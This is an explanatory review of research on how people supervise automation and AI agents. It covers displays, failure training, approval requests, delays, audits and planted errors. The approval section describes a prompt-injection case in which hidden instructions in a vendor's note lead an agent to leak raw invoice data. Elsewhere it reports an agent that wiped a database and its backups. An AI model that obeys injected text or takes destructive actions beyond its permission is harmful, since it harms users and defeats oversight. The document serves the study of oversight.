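Agents often build each step on the last, so one early mistake can affect everything that follows. If each of 20 steps independently had a 1 per cent chance of introducing such a mistake, about 18 per cent of finished tasks would contain at least one. A person who checked only the later steps might find nothing wrong, because each could be correct given the steps before it.

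*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. One agent that builds web applications wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

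Of the 152 incidents, 114 involved low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, and 38 involved high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. These were 25 per cent of all the low-autonomy incidents in the collection and 16 per cent of the high-autonomy ones. The lower share for high autonomy doesn't show that people notice errors more reliably when agents do more on their own, because an error that nobody discovers can't appear in the collection. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people have reported, not how common each failure is.

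Their two levels of autonomy also don't separate recommending from implementing, because the high-autonomy group includes both agents whose proposals a person has to approve and agents that act without asking.

Errors in completed actions may be especially likely to be missing from such databases, because someone has to look back at what the agent did to find them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, found that only 20 per cent of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions.

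## Displays that help people notice failures

Logs and traces help only people who go back and read them, but a display can also help while the automation is running. It can help a supervisor notice a problem, diagnose it correctly, or act on it. Researchers have tested several such displays in simulations of air traffic, aircraft, ships and power plants, but few have measured noticing, diagnosis and action separately.

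### A tool for checking the automation

Air traffic controllers can draw a line between two points on the radar screen and read off the distance and direction. *Range and Bearing Tool* describes how they use it to measure how far two aircraft are from the point where their paths cross. Suppose both aircraft fly at the same speed and altitude, one 40 miles from the crossing point and the other 43. When the first gets there, the second will be three miles away, less than the required five-mile separation.

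In a 2024 experiment, Bowden, Long and Loft tested an optional tool for checking whether aircraft would conflict. One group had both automation and the tool, a second had only the automation, and a third had the tool but worked by hand. The automation failed once.

Among people with automation, those with the tool intervened sooner and raised fewer false alarms. The tool probably helped them tell real conflicts from harmless pairs, because if it had only made them more willing to intervene, they would have raised more false alarms.

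People with both automation and the tool still intervened later than people who worked by hand with the tool, although both groups opened it at the same time. If opening the tool is a sign that someone has noticed a suspicious pair, people with automation noticed it as early as the others but then took longer to decide what to do.

Supervisors have a good reason to hesitate when the tool shows that two aircraft will conflict. They have to weigh that reading against the automation's record, which a manual controller doesn't have to consider. If failures are rare, one sign of trouble may not be enough to convince them that the automation has failed. Some supervisors may also have waited to see whether the automation would still resolve the conflict.

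This is the best evidence so far that people can see a failure in time and still be slow to overrule the automation, but it is indirect. People working by hand may have opened the tool as a routine part of their search, while supervisors may have opened it only when something looked odd, so similar timing doesn't necessarily mean the two groups were equally suspicious. The experiment also had no group that worked by hand without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool helps supervisors more than it helps people working by hand.

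Putting such raw data next to the automation's output takes up space and time. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and a line for every pair would obscure the map. A tool that supervisors can choose to use avoids the clutter, but they have to pick the right pair. People who came to rely on the tool would also be exposed to its errors.

### Stating the condition or commanding an action

Pilots in icing conditions need to diagnose problems quickly and correctly. Ice on the wings or tail can cause a stall, but the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose if the wing has stalled and pulls back if the tail has. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93 per cent relied mainly on sight to detect ice. But pilots can't always see the tail, and they look only if they already suspect ice.

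Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two displays for helping pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Of 27 pilots, nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. The displays' information was right 70 per cent of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had some evidence that didn't come from the displays.

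Both displays helped pilots when they were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong display than with no aid. In an example chart from Bragg and colleagues, pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would raise the stall rate to about 39 per cent, and an aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match having none. These estimates are rough because the chart doesn't separate the two displays, and the 89 per cent may come from very few approaches, since eight stalls in nine would give that figure.

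Wrong information was especially harmful when the display gave a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot whose status display wrongly shows ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the airframe is shaking but the controls are not. A command lets the pilot act without making that choice. Because both groups had a display that told them about the ice, the displays affected diagnosis and the choice of action more than noticing the ice.

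Neither display carried out an action, so this comparison is between kinds of advice. It suggests that errors can become more harmful even when automation does not take over the action. The spacecraft experiment found no reliable evidence that students followed a wrong diagnosis less often than a wrong recommendation, but they had more time to check than a pilot close to a stall.

Status displays also have a drawback, because people need time to work out the response. Sarter and Schroeder preferred them in high-risk work unless the aid was perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues thought a command might be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, and a status display better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious.

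### Showing how sure the automation is

A pilot can't work out which advice to doubt just from knowing that an aid is right 70 per cent of the time. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated measure of its confidence.

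Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence level had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. At least some of the benefit therefore came after the pilot had acted, when a low confidence level and the aircraft's failure to recover both indicated that the first response was wrong.

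A similar display did not reliably help students steering a simulated ship. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 56 psychology students to avoid collisions with the help of an aid that recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Half of the students saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. The ratings had no reliable effect on how often students followed the aid, how much they trusted it or how safely they steered.

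When the aid recommended the wrong turn, students who were shown ratings followed it 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for the others (*p* = .27). The display was meant to help people reject bad advice, so the difference was in the wrong direction. The experiment doesn't establish that ratings have no effect on whether people follow bad advice, because the Bayes factor in favour of no difference was about 2.2, which is below the threshold for weak evidence on the scale that Loft cites.

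The ratings may have been part of the problem. The table compares them with the aid's actual record and shows how often students in both groups combined followed the aid.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Correct turn recommendations | How often students followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73.4% |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64.3% |

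The aid was always right on the easy problems and right only a little more than half the time on the hard ones, but the ratings differed by at most 15 points. A student who saw 68 per cent on one trial and 76 on the next had little reason to treat them differently. Students also followed the aid less on hard problems, whether because the problems looked hard or because they had learned from the score after each trial that the aid often failed on them. Since the two groups followed the aid about equally often overall, students may have learned little from the ratings that they didn't already know.

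The two tasks also differed, which could explain the conflicting results. Pilots with the updated display reversed their mistakes more often, but students had eight seconds to choose a turn and could not change it afterwards. Confidence information may be more useful for reconsidering an action than for judging advice before taking it. Expertise is another possible explanation, because the pilots were instructors with years of flying experience.

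The main danger of a confidence display is that people will stop checking when confidence is high. The ship experiment did not test this, because the aid was never wrong when its confidence rating was in the highest band.

### Explaining what the automation takes into account

Confidence ratings are one form of transparency, which means showing people what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Designers can also explain the automation's reasoning before anyone uses it. Pharmer and colleagues tried this in another experiment with 72 students and the same ship task.

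The students had learned a collision rule that generally favours turning right, to pass behind the other ship. In an earlier experiment, the aid had ignored this rule, and students had often rejected its advice to turn left. In the new version, the aid gave weight to the rule, and the instructions said so. Students now followed correct advice to turn left 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent before. But the paper also gives the earlier figure as 63 per cent, perhaps for a different set of trials, which would mean there was no improvement.

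The paper is also inconsistent about safety. The abstract credits the explanation with better performance, but the general discussion reports that the ships passed each other at about the same distance as in the earlier experiment. The aid's method and the instructions both changed between experiments, and every group in the new one received the explanation, so its effect is hard to determine.

Students barely distinguished wrong advice from correct advice. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time and correct turn advice 72 per cent of the time. The rate for wrong advice was down from 85 per cent in the earlier experiment, but given how close the two rates were, the drop is weak evidence that students were better at noticing failures.

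Transparency has helped more in other studies. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. In six of them, people judged proposals from the automation, such as plans for sending out unmanned vehicles. Three of the six found that people made more accurate decisions about proposals when they could see more of the automation's reasoning, predictions or uncertainty. At least one of those three also found that people rejected more of the bad proposals and accepted more of the good ones, which shows that they judged the proposals better rather than just becoming more suspicious.

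Transparency seems to require only modest extra effort. Only two experiments in the review found that it increased mental workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read. Transparency slowed responses to proposals in one experiment and sped up evaluation in another.

The review is less informative about whether people intervene. In another six experiments, people monitored the automation but never had to take over, so those experiments can't show whether transparency would have led anyone to step in. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the work, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

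### Marking automatic actions where they take effect

An explanation of a recommendation comes before the action, but once automation has acted, a supervisor needs to see that something has changed and that the automation changed it. The closest tests of this with professionals are three experiments in nuclear control rooms, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe in their review.

In the first two experiments, licensed operators saw automatic activity displayed next to the components it affected. They also had dedicated displays for controllers and programs, and the second experiment added spoken feedback. Operators with these displays detected more process deviations, responded faster to disturbances and found the work less complex. In these experiments, transparency seems to have helped operators notice problems as well as deal with them.

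Operators reported better situation awareness only when the spoken feedback explained what equipment had failed and why. Marking an action may therefore help people see that something has happened without helping them understand it.

The third experiment used automation that ran the whole plant during a cold start-up. Separate displays showed the automation's current step, next actions, alerts and past actions. Operators with these displays detected fewer process deviations and checked the plant's information less often. They did not achieve their goals any better or report a lower workload.

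Operators may have read the automation's account of its work when they should have been looking at the plant. The checklist of an AI agent's work carried the same risk, since it made reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors. The operators in the earlier experiments also had some separate displays and worked with a different kind of automation, so the comparison does not establish that information should always go beside the component.

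A plain log of completed actions is unlikely to be enough to help people notice failures. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the log gave the aircraft, action and time for every conflict that the automation resolved, but it was on a different monitor from the map. It also listed the participant's own actions, so a supervisor would have had to pick out the automation's entries. No mark or log entry can reveal an action the automation failed to take unless the display also shows what it should have done.

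Showing the automation's goal beside the actual state could help with such omissions. If a display shows that a valve should be open but is closed, the operator doesn't have to remember the plan. The review's drone experiments come closest to testing this. People had better situation awareness when they could see a drone's past, present and projected path, and there was some evidence that transparency helped them begin evasive manoeuvres sooner. However, people's awareness did not improve when a robot that already described its observations and actions also stated what it expected to happen.

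The automation's stated goal can also differ from what the operator wants, in which case the actual state will match the goal even though the automation is doing the wrong thing. The actual state must also come from a separate measurement, because a valve display that only repeats the automation's last command will show "open" even if the valve is stuck closed.

These experiments support showing automatic activity where operators already look. None of them varied only whether the display marked an action as the machine's, so they don't show how much marking a completed entry would reduce missed errors. When software enters hundreds of correct labels for each wrong one, marking every label doesn't help people find the error.

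### Alerts from a second source

A supervisor who isn't looking at the right part of a display may need an alert. Nikolic and Sarter found that the most effective visual alert in a busy cockpit stretched horizontally across the pilot's forward view. Bragg and colleagues used this finding in their icing display, where a horizontal strip extends to surround the affected system, to catch the pilot's attention and direct it to that system.

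The icing team also tested vibrating cues on 24 pilots, because cockpit displays already make heavy demands on the eyes. They wanted to see whether cues about the onset, location and severity of ice would interfere with what pilots already see and hear. They called the results promising but gave no detection rates in their summary. Such alerts are mainly meant to help people notice a problem, and the pilot must still work out what to do.

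An alert protects against the automation's errors only if the same fault doesn't also affect the alert. On flight 1951, the stick shaker did not depend on the faulty altimeter, and it finally alerted the crew to the danger. On the 737 MAX, the false angle-of-attack reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, so the warning added to the confusion. A confidence rating has a similar weakness because it comes from the same system as the advice it rates.

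Even an independent alert will produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of failures and also goes off for 2 per cent of correct actions. About 31 per cent of alerts will be real if one action in 100 fails, but only about 4 per cent if one in 1,000 fails. An operator who has to investigate more than 20 false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore them, and may have good reason to. Raising the alert's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures.

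A second alert's silence is a problem if people treat it as a sign that all is well. They did so in the air traffic experiment, where highlighting sped up detection when it worked but led to many more misses when it failed. A second alert catches some of the first system's failures, but it also gives people a reason to stop looking for the rest.

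## Procedures and training that help people notice failures

Organisations can also change how supervisors prepare, who checks with them and when they check, without changing the display. Studies with human participants have tested training, crews, returns to manual control and approval requests. The case for delayed execution, audits and planted errors rests more on calculation and argument than on such studies.

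### Training in which the automation fails

People often catch a second failure after missing the first, so a trainer might stage the first one during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, on the spacecraft life-support task. When a fault occurred, an aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, which the student then carried out.

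All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of practice, half of them used an aid that handled all ten faults correctly, and the other half used one that gave no alarm for two of the ten. Students had to record every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how they had done. Without that feedback, anyone who missed a silent failure would have learned only that the aid worked.

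In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18.2 per cent of those who had experienced failures during practice. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, so did 22.2 per cent of the first group and 18.2 per cent of the second. The first group had apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the second had from practice. Failure training therefore seems most useful for the first real failure, which may be the only one that a supervisor of very reliable automation encounters.

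The training helped only with missing alarms. While the aid reported no fault, students who had practised with failures looked at about 19 readings a minute, against 14 for the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly, and when it gave a wrong one at the end, 74 per cent of all students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In contrast, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's later diagnoses more carefully, but looked at the readings no more often while it reported no fault.

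A training programme should probably include every kind of failure that matters in the job. For implementation automation, that means wrong actions the machine has already completed, which neither experiment included.

It isn't clear how long the benefit lasts. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who experienced an early failure were still checking more than the others two hours later. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, breaks down the final results of that experiment. None of the 22 early-failure students tested after five correct diagnoses accepted the final wrong diagnosis, while two of the 22 tested after 20 correct diagnoses did. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection was wearing off. Two hours is also much shorter than the months that may pass between a training course and a failure at work.

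### Warnings, accountability and a second person

Training with simulated failures takes time, so an employer might prefer telling people to check or adding a colleague. Skitka tested both approaches in an experiment with 144 students, who flew four simulated flights either alone or in pairs. The monitoring aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and worked on multiplication problems.

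Some students were told that they could verify the aid's directives, and others were told that they had to. A third group was also told about the tendency to rely too much on such aids, the two kinds of error this produces and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify directives and 3.31 for those told they must. Explaining automation bias therefore helped more than ordering people to check, and the "Verify" prompt made no difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. These results qualify that conclusion, although students who had the explanation still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives.

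None of the instructions reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Bahner's students also missed most first failures after a warning. This may be because a wrong directive gives people something to check at a particular moment, but when an announcement is missing, nothing reminds them of what they have learned.

The second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Across both crews and solo students, an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events were missed, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, so the paired students evidently did not monitor the events independently. Each may have left some of the watching to the other, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic to do. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made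 more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes as they did alone.

Professional pilots flying in pairs also made these errors in a companion simulation, but it had no solo pilots for comparison, so a trained crew with separate duties might still do better. A second person probably helps most when they use different evidence and reach a judgement before hearing the first person's. Neither Skitka's experiment nor the companion simulation tested that arrangement.

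Making people answerable for their performance may not remedy shared responsibility, because an employer can assign responsibility much more easily than it can make people feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed different accountability demands on airline pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Similarly, students in Skitka's research who felt they had handed responsibility to the aid made more errors.

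The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. An organisation that relies on people to report what they checked may therefore get honest but wrong answers.

### Short returns to manual control

Occasionally giving supervisors the automated task back can also keep them involved. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people track a target and manage fuel while an automated routine handled the engine task. In the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had been poor did so.

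Both arrangements improved monitoring after the automation resumed. The experiment continued for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, which is too short to determine how often people at work would need a manual period.

These arrangements are early examples of adaptive automation, in which the degree of automation changes during the work in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise automation failures and recover from them, though O'Hara and Higgins described the research as limited.

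Results depend on what triggers the switch between manual and automatic control. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used electrical signals from the scalp to estimate each person's engagement, and switched a tracking task between the two modes based on that estimate. Another group got the same schedule of switches, but their own brain signals did not affect it.

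The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, including on the separate task of detecting automation failures. People prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own signals controlled the switching. Because both groups kept returning to manual tracking, the experiment tested the timing of the returns and can't show whether returning helped. People also took back tracking while monitoring a different task for failures, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues had returned the monitored task itself.

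In a second experiment, people pressed a button to turn automation on for ten seconds at a time. They managed resources worse and reported more workload than people whose automation came on at the same times without their having to choose. Deciding when to automate is also a task, and someone who is already overloaded may do it badly.

A return to manual control also has to be safe. A ship's officer can plot a position by hand every few hours, but if decisions were automated because people are too slow to make them, a supervisor can't take them over.

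### What approval adds

An approval step requires someone to decide before the software acts, which turns implementation automation into recommendation automation for that one action. The software prepares the action and stops, and an interface describes it to a reviewer. The reviewer compares it with what the user wanted and what has happened so far, then approves or denies it. If the reviewer approves, the software should carry out exactly the action the reviewer saw.

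A reviewer can read every word of an approval request and still miss a failure. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user allows emails, the auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

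Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. One kind of request, which they call a ledger, contained the same facts as the full log but linked them. For the invoice request, the ledger showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now transfer it to the auditor, but it included no judgment of whether this was a violation.

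| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

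Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimate is uncertain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger.

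Consequence statements may also miss violations. The volunteers saw correct ones, but in a separate test without people, the software that tracks where files come from detected 89.2 per cent of violations. A reviewer who relied on its statements would have no warning of the rest. When Hossain and colleagues let this software block actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. That result isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' approval rates, but where the user's instruction is clear enough for software to check, an automatic block may protect people better than asking them another question.

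### How often to ask

Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which gave volunteers good reason to read them. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and reviewers using the ledger perform as well as the volunteers did. They would stop about eight of the 10 unsafe actions but also refuse about 140 safe ones, so only about 5 per cent of refusals would be justified. At 33 seconds each, the 1,000 decisions would take more than nine hours.

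Few people would keep that up. After hundreds of harmless requests, reviewers have learned that approving is nearly always right and that refusing delays the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The reviewer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. Hossain's sessions lasted about 20 minutes with 12 decisions, too short to show whether a better request would prevent this fatigue.

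Asking users to confirm progress less often saves their attention, but lets more work build on an early mistake. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Zhou and colleagues of when agents should ask for confirmation. A simple calculation, separate from that model, shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 20 one-minute steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, and an error wastes all the work from that step until the next confirmation. Each confirmation takes 15 seconds and always reveals any error.

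| When the agent asks | Time spent confirming | Expected wasted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 5.0 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| After every five steps | 1.0 minute | 1.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Only at the end | 0.25 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

Asking every five steps is best here because it balances the effort of asking against the effort of repeating work after a failure. But the calculation assumes that people can repeat the work and that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. If step seven sends a payment, asking after step ten is too late to stop it.

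That is the argument for asking only at consequential or irreversible steps, such as paying, publishing, deleting or granting access. An agent could then read files and write drafts without interruption. In the invoice example, however, copying rows into a draft determines whether the later email is safe, even though the copying looks harmless and is easy to undo. Requests at consequential steps therefore have to cover the steps that led to them.

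Someone must also decide in advance which steps require approval. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action blocked more unwanted actions than people who wrote standing rules about when the agent had to ask. Most of those rules still required the agent to ask, so this is weak evidence against selective requests in general. It does suggest that asking users to write the rules is no substitute for designing good ones. A fair test would give people a full working day of mostly safe actions and compare requests at every step with requests only at steps that experts had chosen.

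### Delaying and reversing actions

An organisation can also accept that people will notice some errors late and try to reduce the harm those errors cause, for example by holding an action for a while before it takes effect. An email might wait ten minutes in an outbox, or a batch of label changes might take effect at the end of a watch. The work carries on in the meantime, so there is less pressure to approve quickly. This may be why the spacecraft operators with a fixed veto interval checked more.

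Delaying an action, such as sending an email, helps people catch errors only if someone checks it during the delay. If they think the email has already gone, a longer delay gives them no more reason to reread it. Delay therefore works best with a scheduled review or an independent automatic check, and it can't help when the action is urgent, as in a cockpit.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to find an error. Software can save the old version of a file before changing it, or move deleted records to a store that the automation can't reach. The separate store matters because an agent with access to a database and its backups can destroy both, as one did in nine seconds.

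Undoing an action may not undo its effects. If another crew has already acted on a wrong ship label, correcting the label won't call the crew back. With a record of which later work used the wrong entry, people could at least find what else needs correcting. The software that Hossain and colleagues built keeps such a record of files to help reviewers before an action, and the same record could guide repairs afterwards. Confidential data can't be recalled once someone outside has read it, so disclosing it still requires a check beforehand.

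### Audits after the fact

Auditing a sample of completed actions takes far less work than approving every action, but it finds few of the errors. Suppose automation completes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are wrong. An auditor who checks 500 actions at random, and recognises every error among them, will find about 5 of the 100 errors.

A random audit is better at measuring the error rate. Finding five errors in 500 actions suggests a rate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a jump in the true rate to 5 per cent.

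Auditors can concentrate on risky actions to find more errors with the same effort. Suppose a screening rule marks 1,000 of the 10,000 actions as high risk. The table shows how many errors 500 perfect checks would find on average, depending on how many of the 100 errors are in the high-risk group.

| How the auditor chooses 500 actions | 60 errors in high-risk group | 10 errors in high-risk group | 2 errors in high-risk group |
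|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All from the high-risk group | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| 400 from the high-risk group, 100 from the rest | 24 | 5 | 2 |

A good rule for choosing which actions to check finds six times as many errors as random selection. A rule that picks actions no better than chance finds no more errors than random selection, and one that favors actions with fewer errors finds fewer. An auditor who checks only the high-risk group would also never learn that the rule had missed something. If the rule is good, reserving 100 checks for a random sample of the remaining actions means detecting about six fewer errors, and those checks have only about a one in three chance of finding any of the 40 errors outside the group.

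Risk should include both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. An auditor may reasonably check a rare kind of payment before common spelling corrections, even if more of the corrections are wrong.

All these figures fall if auditors miss errors in the work they check. In the two main studies of people checking AI agents' work, participants missed about half of the errors. At that rate, the random audit would find 2.5 errors instead of 5, and the best directed audit 15 instead of 30. The error rate estimated from the random audit would also be about half the true rate, so an organisation could conclude that its automation works well when its auditors are missing errors.

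### Planted errors

An organisation can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in known places. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 40 per cent, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 64 per cent. The planted errors must resemble real ones, since a reviewer who catches obvious errors may still miss subtle ones. If reviewers miss a planted error, the organisation must stop it before it takes effect.

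Planted errors might improve detection as well as measure it. If one real action in 1,000 is wrong, adding nine planted errors per 1,000 actions makes failures about ten times as common. In the earlier example, where a rational observer treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, going from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100 cut the miss rate from 56 to 16 per cent. It would also raise needless interventions from about 1.6 to 16 per cent of sound actions. Reviewers would have a reason to become this much readier to intervene only if missing a planted error counted against them as much as missing a real one.

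The failure-training experiments give some support to planting errors, because students who had seen the aid fail checked more. They also suggest that planting wrong recommendations may do little to help people detect missing actions, so the planted errors should include both. Planting them throughout the work might also keep the effect of training from fading, but testing this would require a study lasting months.

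### When a check only moves the blame

Each extra check makes someone responsible for approving an action. If the action turns out badly, the organisation can blame that person, even if they had no realistic chance of seeing the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes this objection to current practice. Companies and governments tell users to check what agents do, but agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than users can follow, and users mostly lack the means to check them. The paper also argues that long use of AI weakens the skills that checking requires.

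Under the proposed remedies, companies that build agents would add deliberate pauses at important points and help users regain situation awareness. Organisations that use agents would rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill at the underlying task. These proposals are based on earlier research, not on a trial with people supervising agents. The pauses may not help by themselves, since in Skitka's experiment a prompt to verify had no effect when it added no information.

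The position paper also warns of a feedback loop. If developers use people's responses to train the next version of an agent, tired reviewers who approve bad actions could teach it to repeat them.

The objection is valid for a bare approval prompt. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions, and in the invoice example the description didn't contain the information they needed to spot the problem. The objection is weaker for checks that supply the missing evidence, because unsafe approvals fell by more than 20 points when reviewers could see the instructions and the log. It hardly applies to reversible actions or automatic blocks, which protect people even if they notice nothing.

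Before an employer holds reviewers responsible for missing a kind of error, it should be able to show that people in that job can detect it. The employer can test this by planting errors, as long as reviewers have the same screen, workload and time as on an ordinary day. If most reviewers miss the errors, the approval step is mostly a formality, and the employer should redesign it or stop letting the automation take the action under review.
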